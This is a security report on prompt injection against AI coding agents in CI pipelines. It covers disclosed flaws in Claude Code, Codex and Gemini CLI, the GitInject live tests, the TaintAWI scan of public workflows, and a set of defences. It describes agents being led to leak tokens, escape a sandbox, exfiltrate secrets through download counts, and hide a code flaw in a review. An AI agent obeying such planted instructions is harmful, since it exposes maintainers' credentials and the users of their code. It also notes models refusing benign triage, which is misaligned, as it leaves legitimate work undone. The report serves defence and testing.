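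### Who could start Claude

By default, Anthropic's action starts only for people with write access to the repository. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that this check let through every GitHub App, a kind of automated account, whatever the app's permissions (*Poisoning Claude Code*, 2026).

Anyone can create a GitHub app and use it to open an issue in any public repository, even if no administrator has installed the app there. The action would treat that issue as coming from a trusted source, which would have been reasonable if apps could act only where they were installed. One of the action's two modes also checked that a human had started the run, but the mode Anthropic used to sort issues in Claude Code's repository did not.

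RyotaK then used an issue that looked like an error message, much as Khan had against Cline's workflow. Claude tried to recover from the apparent error by running the commands in it. Claude Code allowed some simple file-reading commands without approval, and these could display the job's environment variables. Claude could then write them into the issue.

The exposed credentials included those a job uses to request an OIDC token. Anthropic's server exchanges that token for another that allows changes to the repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflows. An intruder could therefore get more from the job than its stored secrets.

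The Claude Code Action's own repository ran a similar workflow. RyotaK warns that an attacker could have altered the action and compromised every project that used it, though projects that had pinned it to a commit would have kept the old code.

Anthropic corrected the check on 16 January 2026, four days after RyotaK's report. The next day, RyotaK reported a way to gain access without an app. Anthropic's own triage workflow and the example workflow it offered to customers both let anyone start the agent, through the same setting that Cline's workflow used.

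RyotaK showed that the setting was dangerous even in a job that could only edit issues, a use that Anthropic's documentation allowed. An attacker would first get Claude to reveal the job's token in the run's public summary. When a maintainer later mentioned Claude in an issue, the attacker would use the token to rewrite the issue before Claude fetched it. A second, more privileged workflow would then treat the attacker's text as the maintainer's, because a maintainer had opened the issue. The attacker had to act quickly but could use a program to watch for the right moment.

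Anthropic's action now ignores issues and comments that someone edits after the workflow starts. A later version had a related flaw. Sood writes in *Claude Code Action Bug* that version 1.0.185 checked the permissions of a person from one event but used a different event to filter late comments. People with GitHub's triage role, who can manage issues but not change code, could use the mismatch to insert text. Anthropic rated the flaw high severity. Sood works for CodeAnt, which reported the flaw and sells its own code reviewer.

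### Claude Code's filters on commands and websites

Anthropic also tried to limit what a hijacked agent could do. It turned off the public run summary by default and restricted the GitHub command-line tool. Without that restriction, an agent allowed only to view issues could have leaked a secret by putting it in a web address and giving it to the tool, which would have sent the secret to that address. Anthropic's replacement accepts only an issue number.

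Anthropic also removed sensitive environment variables from the processes that Claude starts. Microsoft found a gap in this protection in April 2026. Shell commands ran in a sandbox without the variables, but Claude's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in Claude Code's main process, which still had the API key. The tool could open a system file that listed that process's variables. Anthropic blocked access to this and similar files six days after Microsoft's report. The key remained in the process, so the fix depended on Anthropic having found every file that could reveal it.

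Novee attacked Claude through an issue in Anthropic's own repository. According to Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, the injection let the researchers execute code on the runner, read files, and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic released several patches during disclosure and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316 to a flaw concerning where Claude could send data.

Anthropic had pre-approved all of huggingface.co for Claude Code's web-fetching tool, so Claude could open any page on the site without permission, even if the workflow's list of allowed tools would have ruled it out. Anyone can publish files on Hugging Face, and OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* explains that the site counts requests for certain files as downloads. A hijacked agent could encode a secret in the files it requested, and the attacker could recover the secret from the download counts.

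Every request to a site also sends it information, and this site published part of what it received. As in Comment and Control, the attacker therefore did not need their own server. Anthropic probably considered the site safe because fetching a page seems only to bring information in.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rates the flaw as medium. That rating is defensible for the flaw alone, because an attacker still needs a successful injection and a secret that Claude can access. In a public triage job, though, Claude can already access a secret and anyone can attempt the injection.

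The flaw affected every version of Claude Code from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. According to Anthropic's advisory, which GitLab reproduces, standard automatic updates had already delivered the fix. People who update by hand had to install it themselves.

### From Codex's issue labels to its npm package

Novee's attack on OpenAI's repository used Codex's configuration file, AGENTS.md. Underhill reports that a workflow ran Codex in several stages and that the agent could write to this file. An instruction planted in an issue could therefore persist in the file, and Codex would read it in later stages as guidance from OpenAI. Checking the text passed to each stage would not have caught this, because the instruction was in AGENTS.md.

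OpenAI separated the stages and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. Underhill describes credential theft in the Claude and Gemini attacks but only lasting control over the agent in the Codex attack, so the Codex attack seems to have been the least damaging of Novee's three. Other projects that run Codex several times in one folder may still have the same weakness.

In November, Worty and Madder (2026), two researchers at Depi, described a longer attack in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*. The attack began with the workflow OpenAI used to label new issues, which anyone could start and which passed the text of each issue to Codex. They write that Depi's scanner had flagged the workflow, but Depi's customers thought the warning was a false positive.

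*Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language account of the research, explains how the attack got past the sandbox. The sandbox limited the agent's access to the network, other processes and files. But GitHub's runner software uses Microsoft's .NET, which opens debugging channels in the machine's temporary folder. The researchers' code used those channels to read the memory of the runner's worker process. There it found the GITHUB_TOKEN and the separate token that runners use for the cache, neither of which was in the agent's own environment.

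The researchers planned to use these tokens to poison a build workflow's cache and run their code in that workflow. They would then create a fake Codex release. When a maintainer deleted the release, a workflow the researchers had prepared would start and request an OIDC token that could publish the official npm package.

The evidence does not fully support Worty and Madder's claim that they gained control over OpenAI's publishing pipeline. Antipov notes that they ran commands and extracted tokens in their own test environment and did not publish a malicious version of Codex. They tested the escape in a sandbox mode that lets the agent write to its working folder, but OpenAI's workflow used a read-only mode, which might have stopped them. GitHub's June restriction on cache writes may also have blocked a later step. The test is good evidence that one sandbox mode failed to protect the runner's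 memory, but it does not show whether an outsider could have reached the npm package.

OpenAI replaced the labelling agent with a direct call to a model that has no tools for running commands. The model can no longer search the runner, but a malicious issue can still cause it to choose the wrong label, and any later script has to treat its output as untrusted. This works for labelling because the task requires only the issue's text, but it wouldn't work for an agent that has to run tests or explore the code.

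### Why the filters kept failing

Guan objects that lists of forbidden commands always miss some, and this applies equally to filters on callers and websites. RyotaK has reported about 50 flaws to Anthropic that let an attacker bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands, so it is reasonable to expect more.

A sandbox is stronger in principle, because it limits what a command can do no matter how the attacker writes it. But it can protect a secret only if it starts before the agent loads any untrusted file and contains every tool the agent can use. Gemini CLI's sandbox started too late, and Claude Code's did not contain every tool. The sandbox Depi tested was running when the attack began, but it left open a channel to a process that held the tokens.

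In all these thefts, the credential, or the means of requesting one, was on the machine where the agent read a stranger's text, so a single gap in the defenses was enough for a theft. Google's decision to stop saving the GITHUB_TOKEN on disk worked better than its command list, because the agent's file-reading commands still couldn't read that token when the list failed.

Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, which says a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Unlike Willison's trifecta, the rule also covers an agent that damages a repository without sending any data out. A public triage agent with a shell and a cloud login breaks the rule even if its owner filters the commands carefully.

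The filters are still useful as a second layer because they can stop simple attacks and make others less reliable, as Lisichkin found when his agent lost its place in the token. But they don't justify leaving a powerful credential in the job.

### Whether attackers used these flaws

In the vendors' defence, researchers found these flaws and the vendors fixed them, often within days. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), the official catalogue entry for the Gemini CLI flaw, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which listed exploitation as "none" on 24 June, two months after the fix. The researchers Lisichkin and Meged carried out the known thefts of credentials from Google's own repositories in these cases, and they reported the flaws to Google.

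The reply is weaker for the Claude Code Action. RyotaK writes that attackers exploited variants of the misconfiguration before the article appeared, citing Cline as an example. There is no public evidence that anyone attacked Anthropic's own repositories in this way, and Cline's agent had broader tool access than Anthropic's. But RyotaK had reported the dangerous setting to Anthropic on 17 January, 11 days before the suspicious issues began appearing in Cline's repository.

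No attack through Hugging Face is publicly known, but one could have gone unnoticed. The requests would have looked like ordinary downloads from a popular site, so neither the victim nor Hugging Face would have had much reason to investigate them.

Antipov found no sign that anyone had tampered with the official Codex package and says its users do not need to install a fix. Nobody has publicly reported an attack that used Novee's AGENTS.md method.

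Finding these flaws did not necessarily require a specialist. Automated scanners at Pillar and Depi found the vulnerable workflows in public files, and an AI model helped Microsoft find the gap in Claude Code after researchers gave the model the source code. Attackers were already searching public workflows too, as the hackerbot-claw account had scanned them for weaknesses in February.

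## GitInject: attacks and defences tested on live workflows

The researchers who attacked the vendors' repositories used different methods on different workflows, so their findings can't show which agents are easiest to hijack or which defences work best. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, an open-source framework, to run the same kinds of attack on several agents. They found that many agents ignore an instruction in a pull request's description but obey the same instruction when the pull request adds it in a configuration file.

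### How GitInject runs an attack

For each test, GitInject creates a temporary public repository with a workflow, source code and the secrets the workflow needs. It then opens a pull request or issue containing the attacker's text, which starts a real run on GitHub. When the run ends, GitInject checks whether the attack worked and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid for every model call, so they could steal live credentials without harming anyone.

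GitInject tried eleven attacks on five workflows, taken from examples that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline published for their agents. It changed only the trigger in Google's example, from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target`, because the agent would otherwise have had no API key for a pull request from a fork.

Some attacks suited only certain workflows, so the study covers 23 combinations of attack and workflow. Fifteen of these worked against at least one model. The researchers ran each combination five times with every model they tried on it, and on GitHub the five runs always gave the same result. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated as high severity.

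Where possible, GitInject judges an attack by its effect on the repository, for example by checking whether a public comment contains the token. Attacks that try to make a reviewer overlook a flaw leave no such trace. For those, another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged from the review whether the attack had worked, and the researchers checked every verdict by hand.

### What simulated tests miss

Many earlier tests of prompt injection, including the benchmarks AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, give the agent imitation tools. When the agent runs a command, the test program makes up a result without using a real machine. Isbarov and colleagues rebuilt a set of pipeline attacks in each benchmark and compared the predictions with live results for 69 attack channels, each a combination of an attack, a model and a task. In live runs, 14 of the 69 worked.

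AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 attacks that succeeded on live workflows (71.4 per cent) and wrongly predicted success for 8 of the 55 that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail, so they missed all 14. Because most attacks did fail, these two still matched the live results 79.7 per cent of the time, compared with 73.9 per cent for AgentDojo.

The simulators gave wrong results because they left out details of a real runner. An agent that obeys an instruction to read the token saved by the checkout step gets a live credential on a real runner, but finds nothing on a simulated machine, which has no such file. Other attacks succeeded in simulation but failed on real runners, where the sandbox hid the token from the agent's commands or blocked a connection to an outside server.

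Six of the ten attack tasks relied by design on something that exists only on a real runner, and the three benchmarks weren't built to imitate one. The 71.4 per cent figure is therefore not a general miss rate for simulators, but the comparison does show that passing a simulated test is poor evidence that a pipeline's secrets are safe.

Live testing also ruled out an attack that had looked serious. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate attack ideas, one of which was to hide instructions in the error message of a failing test. A workflow that repairs failing tests would then pass the message to Claude. Claude moved a release tag to unreviewed code in all five runs when the researchers tried this from the repository owner's account. When they tried it from a fork, the workflow's job never ran, because the job depended on information that GitHub leaves out for forks. They dropped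 the attack from their results because it would work only for someone who could already push to the repository.

### How a pull request supplies the agent's instructions

Projects use files such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md to set a coding style or explain how to run the tests, which only works if the agent gives those files some authority. The Claude Code Action tells the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md.

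This becomes dangerous when the agent reviews a pull request. In a `pull_request` workflow, the checkout step normally gives the runner a copy of the project as it would look after the contribution was merged. If the contributor has added or edited CLAUDE.md, the agent loads their version as instructions before starting the review. In this attack, called configuration-file injection, the file takes effect without anyone merging it.

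Isbarov and colleagues first used this method to steal the GITHUB_TOKEN. They used a configuration file to tell the agent to find the stored token and include it in its review. The attack worked in the Claude workflow even though that workflow used version 6 of the checkout action, which keeps the token outside the project folder, because the agent could still reach it there.

GPT-4o mini, running in OpenAI's Codex workflow, posted the stored token when instructed to in the pull request's description, so the attack did not need the configuration file. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models did not post the token in response to the description alone.

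How far these results apply to attackers from outside a project depends on the project's settings. By default, the agent would not receive a model key when a pull request comes from a fork, and the Claude and Codex actions would not start for someone without write access. An outsider's attack would therefore work only if the project had relaxed these defaults or a maintainer asked the agent to look at the outsider's pull request.

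### The Gemini API key

An attack on Google's agent, Gemini CLI, provides the clearest evidence that the location of an instruction matters. Gemini CLI removes its API key from the environment of the commands it runs, but keeps the key in its own process. The researchers wrote an instruction telling Gemini to recover the key from there.

In GitInject's tests, the instruction failed in all five runs with each of three Gemini models when it was in the pull request's description, but worked five times out of five when it was in GEMINI.md. Both tests used the same key and workflow, so the difference almost certainly came from how much authority the agent gave the text.

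### Attacks on the reviewer's judgement

In a second group of attacks, the pull request added a flawed security module to a web application instead of trying to steal a secret. The module was supposed to check that requests came from the site's own pages, but the way it compared secret values leaked information through small differences in timing, which an attacker could use to guess the value.

The pull request also added a CLAUDE.md file with the claim that a separate security team reviewed such comparisons and an instruction that the reviewer not comment on them. Claude complied, and wrote that the comparisons were handled appropriately and raised only issues unrelated to security. Without the file, Claude found the flaw.

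This attack needs no shell and steals no credentials, so a job that holds no valuable secrets is just as vulnerable to it. It can still lead to theft later if a maintainer trusts the review and merges malicious code, because that code may run in the release job, which holds the publishing credentials. However, the timing flaw was fairly subtle, and the test does not show that the same file would make Claude overlook an obvious backdoor.

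### Results by model

The table counts the attacks that worked, not individual runs. "Ordinary text" means the description of a pull request or the body of an issue. The researchers tried four text attacks on the Claude and Gemini models but only two on the GPT models, because the Codex workflow does not handle issues.

| Model | Ordinary text | Configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
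| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in ordinary text, but only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also resisted the attacks in configuration files. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed the instructions in both configuration files.

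The exact wording of the attacks seems to have mattered little. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten new versions of each of two attacks and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version worked in a configuration file and failed in a pull request's description.

Cline's workflow let anyone start its agent by mentioning the agent in a comment. When it ran on GPT-4o mini, the agent followed instructions in an issue to list the owner's private repositories, and posted the list where anyone who could read the issue could see it. It did not follow the same instructions when it ran on Claude or Gemini.

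The other attack aims to run up the owner's model bill. It fills a pull request's description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and asks for a very long answer. It worked against all four providers' agents. Each successful attack on the agent running Claude Opus 4.7 cost the owner about $1.11. A refusal still cost $0.32, because the model had to read the text first. The attack is much less serious than the theft of a publishing key, but it costs the attacker nothing.

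### GitLab and Hugging Face

Configuration-file injection is not specific to GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues wrote similar Claude Code workflows for GitLab and Hugging Face and repeated two attacks, one on the token and one on the review. Both attacks worked in all five runs on all three platforms when delivered in CLAUDE.md.

Both attacks worked less consistently when the researchers put them in the pull request's description. They failed on GitHub and GitLab. On Hugging Face, one attack stole the token in all five runs, and the other misled the reviewer in one of five. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives a contributor's description the same authority as its operator's instructions, but they did not examine the agent closely enough to confirm this.

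These tests cover one agent and two attacks, in workflows the researchers wrote. They do not show how GitLab's own AI product, GitLab Duo, would behave.

### What five failed attempts can show

Five runs are too few to conclude from the zeros for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 that these models are safe. If an attack fails in all five runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate still extends up to 43.4 per cent. An attack with that success rate would fail in all five runs about 6 per cent of the time.

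Lower success rates are even harder to detect. An attack that works one time in 20 would fail five times in a row about 77 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would still have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anyone can open 20 issues in a public repository, although a maintainer might notice.

Five successful attacks out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 56.6 per cent, but even that rate would be bad enough for a job with a valuable secret. The uncertainty therefore matters more for models that appear safe than for the vulnerable ones.

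GPT-5.4 did less well in a different study. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents on repositories containing planted instructions. Codex was hijacked most often when it ran GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, while Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant. Attacks succeeded most often, and agents raised the fewest alerts, when the user asked the agent to run the tests. The two studies used different attacks and tasks, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but a model that resisted attacks through two configuration files in one workflow may still fail elsewhere.

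### Newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since the GitInject tests. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) tested five of them against 43 real attacks they had found in hidden HTML comments in public issues and pull requests. The models were Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra.

Only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, obeyed any of the injected instructions. It followed 8 of the 43 (19 per cent), including 4 of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. This matters because maintainers are likely to choose a small, cheap model for an agent that runs on every new issue.

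Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, and Sonnet 5.5 in 16. This blocked the attack but left the issue unsorted. In a few cases, the models still refused to answer after Nakibly and Babo removed the hidden text.

The test used imitation tools and recorded only each model's first response. These limits matter less here than in the simulator comparison because the test measured whether a model would try to obey, but an attack that needed several steps could have succeeded after that first response. The attacks also came through ordinary text, which most models in the GitInject study already resisted.

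There is less evidence on how newer models treat configuration files. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) gave agents files that presented removing safety checks as good engineering practice. They tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two open-weight models on 36 tasks in C and C++. Changes in the share of secure results ranged from -8 to +6 percentage points depending on the agent and the version of the file, with no consistent direction. Because each agent did each task only once per condition, the study could not separate a small effect from chance.

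Sonnet 5.5 sometimes followed CLAUDE.md. In one task, it told the developer that it had left out checks because of an instruction in the file, and warned that bad input could cause a failure. The resulting code was insecure, though the model had written secure code without the file. It named the file in about two thirds of its final messages, which would help a developer who read them.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the open-weight models, still wrote insecure code after identifying a file in its reasoning as an adversarial instruction and deciding to ignore it. The study did not test theft, so it does not show whether Sonnet 5.5 would give up a token. It suggests that a newer model may still accept harmful advice from a configuration file if the advice looks like a coding convention.

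### Which defences worked, and what they cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. Four target credentials, four target the reviewer's judgement and one increases the model bill. The researchers also gave each protected agent five legitimate review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Legitimate tasks completed |
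|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Checkout does not store the token | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restricted tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Markdown files removed before the review | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Token not stored, restricted tools and Markdown removed | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Agent runs only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All of the above together | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

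The cheapest defence takes one setting:

```yaml
- uses: actions/checkout@v6
  with:
    # Do not save the job's token on disk
    persist-credentials: false
```

This defence stopped three of the four attacks on credentials without affecting any legitimate task. It did not protect the Gemini API key, which the checkout step never handles.

Restricting the agent's tools stopped all four attacks on credentials, including the theft of the Gemini key, because those attacks relied on shell commands. But it also made the agent fail the one legitimate task that needed a shell. The restriction has to cover other tools too, since Microsoft had shown that Claude Code's file-reading tool could reach a key that its shell commands could not.

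Neither measure protected the reviewer's judgement. Removing Markdown files before the review stopped the three judgement attacks that used configuration files, but not the one written in the pull request's description. It also prevents the agent from reviewing changes to documentation. When it was combined with the two credential defences, only the description attack and the attack that runs up the model bill still worked, and the combination blocked no more legitimate tasks than restricting tools alone.

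Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks, but mainly because they all came from people outside the trusted list. Under this restriction, the agent does not automatically review strangers' work. The restriction would not help if a maintainer had already merged a malicious configuration file.

Taking away the agent's ability to merge stopped none of the nine attacks (last row of the table), because the agent could still leak a token or publish a misleading review. But it does leave the final decision to a person, who might notice what the agent missed.

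The table is more useful for seeing which kinds of attack each defence leaves open than for calculating percentages. Percentages would not mean much outside the study, because the researchers chose the attacks and a single failed task lowers the usefulness score by a fifth.

A project could also warn the agent in a configuration file. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) tested this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*. They hid an instruction in a project's README file telling the agent to run a script, and added an AGENTS.md file telling it not to run scripts found in the repository. The warning reduced the attack's success rate from 25.7 to 10.2 per cent, with 1,000 sessions in each condition. However, if a workflow loads AGENTS.md from the pull request, the attacker could delete the warning.

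### Loading configuration from the base branch

Anthropic's defence is more precise than removing every Markdown file. Before the Claude Code Action starts the agent, it replaces certain configuration files from the pull request with the versions on the base branch, which the maintainers control. Claude still receives the project's guidance, but a contributor's changes to it do not take effect until someone merges them.

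Anthropic introduced this after a researcher reported an attack that did not involve the model. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), the action loaded `.mcp.json`, a file listing MCP servers, from the pull request and enabled every server in it. A malicious file could therefore run code on the runner and steal the workflow's secrets. Version 1.0.74 restores that file and the `.claude` settings folder from the base branch. According to OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), projects that had pinned an older version had to update it themselves.

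By late April 2026, Anthropic had also added the CLAUDE.md file in the project's top folder to the list. In *fix*, a proposed change to the action, the GitHub user mahangu (2026) pointed out that Claude Code also loads CLAUDE.md files from subfolders, which the list did not cover, so a contributor could put the same instructions there.

A defence that relies on a list of file names has to be extended whenever the vendor adds a new kind of configuration. Isbarov and colleagues note that Gemini CLI now loads custom commands from another type of file, and that the Claude action accepts custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. They did not test these as ways to attack an agent.

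For workflows that run with the base repository's secrets, Anthropic recommends checking out the base branch in the main folder and, if the agent needs the contributor's files, putting them in a subfolder. This keeps the contributor's settings out of the folder where Claude Code starts. But if mahangu is right about subfolders, Claude might still load a contributor's CLAUDE.md file as instructions. GitHub's checkout action also now blocks checking out the contributor's files by default in `pull_request_target` workflows, so maintainers may have to turn off that protection to follow Anthropic's subfolder advice.

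With Anthropic's changes, a current version of its action may do better than the one in the GitInject study. The changes do not extend to Anthropic's lower-level `claude-code-base-action`, which does not restore configuration files or check who started the run.

### How far better models help

The GitInject results give some support to the view that better models will solve prompt injection. GPT-4o mini followed the injected instructions in every attack in the model table, while GPT-5.4 followed none, and Claude Opus 4.7 resisted files that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed every time. Four of the five newer models that Nakibly and Babo tested resisted all 43 real attacks.

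Isbarov and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that once a workflow has loaded a stranger's configuration file as trusted guidance, the model cannot distinguish it from one the owner wrote. This slightly overstates the problem, because two models did resist. A model that may be unable to identify a file's author can still recognise an instruction no sensible owner would give a reviewer, such as publishing a token.

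That kind of judgement is harder when the instruction is plausible. A large company might really have a separate team that reviews security code, so a model that refused to follow the restriction in the CLAUDE.md attack would sometimes be disobeying its legitimate operator. Even a better model couldn't tell from the text alone whether the restriction was legitimate, but a workflow can settle the question by loading CLAUDE.md from the base branch.

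There is a strong case for protecting secrets by changing the workflow. If the checkout step never saves a token, no model can find it on disk, however persuasive the attacker is, and this change had no downside in these tests. The same reasoning supports keeping publishing keys in a separate job. A maintainer who relies on the model instead has to repeat the tests whenever the vendor releases a new model or the project switches to a cheaper one.

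Workflow settings can do less to protect the reviewing agent's judgement. They can keep a stranger's text out of the agent's trusted instructions, but the agent still has to read the contribution, and an argument in the description may persuade it to ignore a flaw. This attack worked against GPT-4o mini and two Gemini Flash models but not against GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so a better model helps. A maintainer who merges code because an agent approved it is relying on the model to resist such arguments.

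## How many public workflows are exposed

GitInject tested five workflows closely. Two larger studies, both from May 2026, tried to find out how many public workflows have similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI, a program that reads workflow files without running them, and applied it to 13,392 agentic workflows from 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519, and the researchers checked each by hand. They judged 496 exploitable, of which 343 were previously unknown.

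Agentic Workflow Injection is a flaw in which a workflow puts an outsider's text into a model's prompt and the text then influences what the workflow does with its own permissions.

### How TaintAWI traces a stranger's text

TaintAWI uses taint analysis, a common way of finding injection flaws. TaintAWI marks untrusted data where it enters and tracks where it goes. Here the untrusted data is the parts of a GitHub event that an outsider can write, such as an issue title, a comment or a branch name.

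To follow this text, the program needs to know how each published action handles it. Wang and colleagues collected 1,033 AI-related actions, mostly from GitHub's Marketplace. A language model read each action's documentation and recorded which inputs become prompts, which outputs a model writes, and whether the action checks who started it. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 records and agreed with 95.9 per cent of the entries. They also reviewed all the widely used actions.

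TaintAWI then maps how values move through each workflow file. If a workflow copies an issue's title into an environment variable and passes the variable to an action, the map links all three. It also links values that pass from one job to another or through a simple shell script. Nobody can tell from a workflow file what a model will write, so if a stranger's text goes into a prompt, TaintAWI treats the model's answer as untrusted too.

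The program looks for two patterns:

- In **prompt-to-agent**, an outsider's text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools, and may steer how the agent uses them. The attack on Cline's triage agent worked this way.
- In **prompt-to-script**, the text influences a model's written answer, and a later script with its own permissions acts on that answer. The model may have no tools at all.

Finally, TaintAWI excludes workflows that a stranger cannot start. Of the 881 workflows it found with one of these patterns, it dropped 362 (41 per cent) because they had an effective check. The check could be part of the action or a condition in the workflow file, such as one that admits only collaborators. TaintAWI does not count a setting that admits everyone, or a sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions, as an effective check.

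The whole scan took about 12 minutes on one server, so attackers could afford to run something similar.

### An issue summary that reaches the shell

GitHub publishes template workflows for projects to copy. One of them summarises each new issue and posts the summary as a comment. It uses `actions/ai-inference`, GitHub's action for sending a prompt to a model and getting text back. An abridged version of the original looks like this:

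```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
jobs:
  summary:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      issues: write
      models: read
      contents: read
    steps:
      - id: inference
        uses: actions/ai-inference@v1
        with:
          prompt: |
            Summarize this issue in one paragraph.
            Title: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
            Body: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}
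      # Unsafe: the model's answer becomes part of the script
      - run: gh issue comment $ISSUE_NUMBER --body '${{ steps.inference.outputs.response }}'
        env:
          RESPONSE: ${{ steps.inference.outputs.response }}
          ISSUE_NUMBER: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.GITHUB_TOKEN }}
```

The model in this workflow can only write text, but GitHub pastes its answer into the last command before the shell reads it, as elementary-data's workflow did with comments. The single quotation marks around the answer are meant to make the shell treat it as one piece of text. An apostrophe in the answer closes the quotation early, and the shell reads what follows as code. Even a harmless summary containing the word "doesn't" could break the command. An attacker would try to get the model to write an apostrophe followed by a command.

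This may be easier than persuading an agent to reveal a token, because the model only has to repeat some text from the issue, as summaries normally do.

The safe form changes one line:

```yaml
      # Safe: the shell receives the answer as a value
      - run: gh issue comment "$ISSUE_NUMBER" --body "$RESPONSE"
```

The template had already put the answer in a variable called `RESPONSE`, but the command didn't use it. GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026, but projects that had copied the old version kept the flaw, and they account for 93 of TaintAWI's 519 findings.

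GitHub (2023) had recommended environment variables for untrusted text years earlier, but someone could easily miss that a model's answer is untrusted too. GitHub's *Script injections* tells authors to look out for field names ending in words such as `title`, `body` or `ref`, while the name of the field that holds the model's answer ends in `response`.

The safe form stops the answer from running as code, but an attacker may still influence what the comment says, such as by adding a malicious link. If a script uses the answer to make a decision, it must also check that the answer is acceptable. Google's example workflow for sorting issues checked that Gemini's labels were valid, but not that the issue number in its answer was one Gemini had been given to sort. A malicious issue could therefore cause the workflow to relabel a different issue.

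### Where the flaws are concentrated

Of the 496 exploitable workflows, 419 (84.5 per cent) had the prompt-to-script pattern and 103 had prompt-to-agent, including 26 with both. In 429 (86.5 per cent), the untrusted text came from an issue's title or body. And 393 (79.2 per cent) used `ai-inference`, which is far more than its share of the sample:

| Action | Workflows in the sample | Judged exploitable | Share |
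|---|---|---|---|
| `ai-inference` | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| `run-gemini-cli` | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| `claude-code-base-action` | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| `codex-action` | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| `claude-code-action` | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The figure in the last row is probably low mainly because the Claude Code Action, by default, does not run for people without write access. The `ai-inference` action has no such check. GitHub also encouraged maintainers to use it on text from strangers by publishing examples that put issue titles and bodies straight into the prompt. In another tutorial, GitHub passed the model's answer to the next step through an environment variable, so the company knew of this safer method but did not use it everywhere.

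Much of this exposure has probably disappeared since the study. The `ai-inference` action got its answers from GitHub Models, which GitHub shut down on 30 July (GitHub, 2026). A workflow that still depends on it gets no answer, so no model output reaches the shell. Workflows whose owners switched to another model provider may still be exposed. Without the `ai-inference` workflows, TaintAWI's count falls to 103 out of 12,597, or 0.8 per cent.

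### Who may start a published action

Only 21 of the 1,033 actions let a workflow's author control who may start them. This figure overstates the exposure because 301 of the actions do not use a language model and most usage is concentrated in a few actions. The Claude Code Action and the Codex Action, which together appear in about two fifths of the sampled workflows, both check who started them.

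*The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, from the cloud security company Wiz, reports that those two were the only popular AI actions it examined that required write access by default. It lists `ai-inference`, `run-gemini-cli` and Claude Code Security Review among those without a check.

A check built into the action matters because authors rarely add their own. Among the 881 workflows in which TaintAWI found one of its patterns, the action's check protected 335, while a condition in the workflow file protected only 56. (Some had both.) For comment-triggered workflows that use an action without a check, Wiz recommends a condition like this:

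```yaml
jobs:
  ai-review:
    # Run only when a project member or collaborator comments
    if: |
      contains(fromJSON('["OWNER","MEMBER","COLLABORATOR"]'),
        github.event.comment.author_association)
```

This suits an agent that maintainers call on for reviews, but not one that has to answer strangers.

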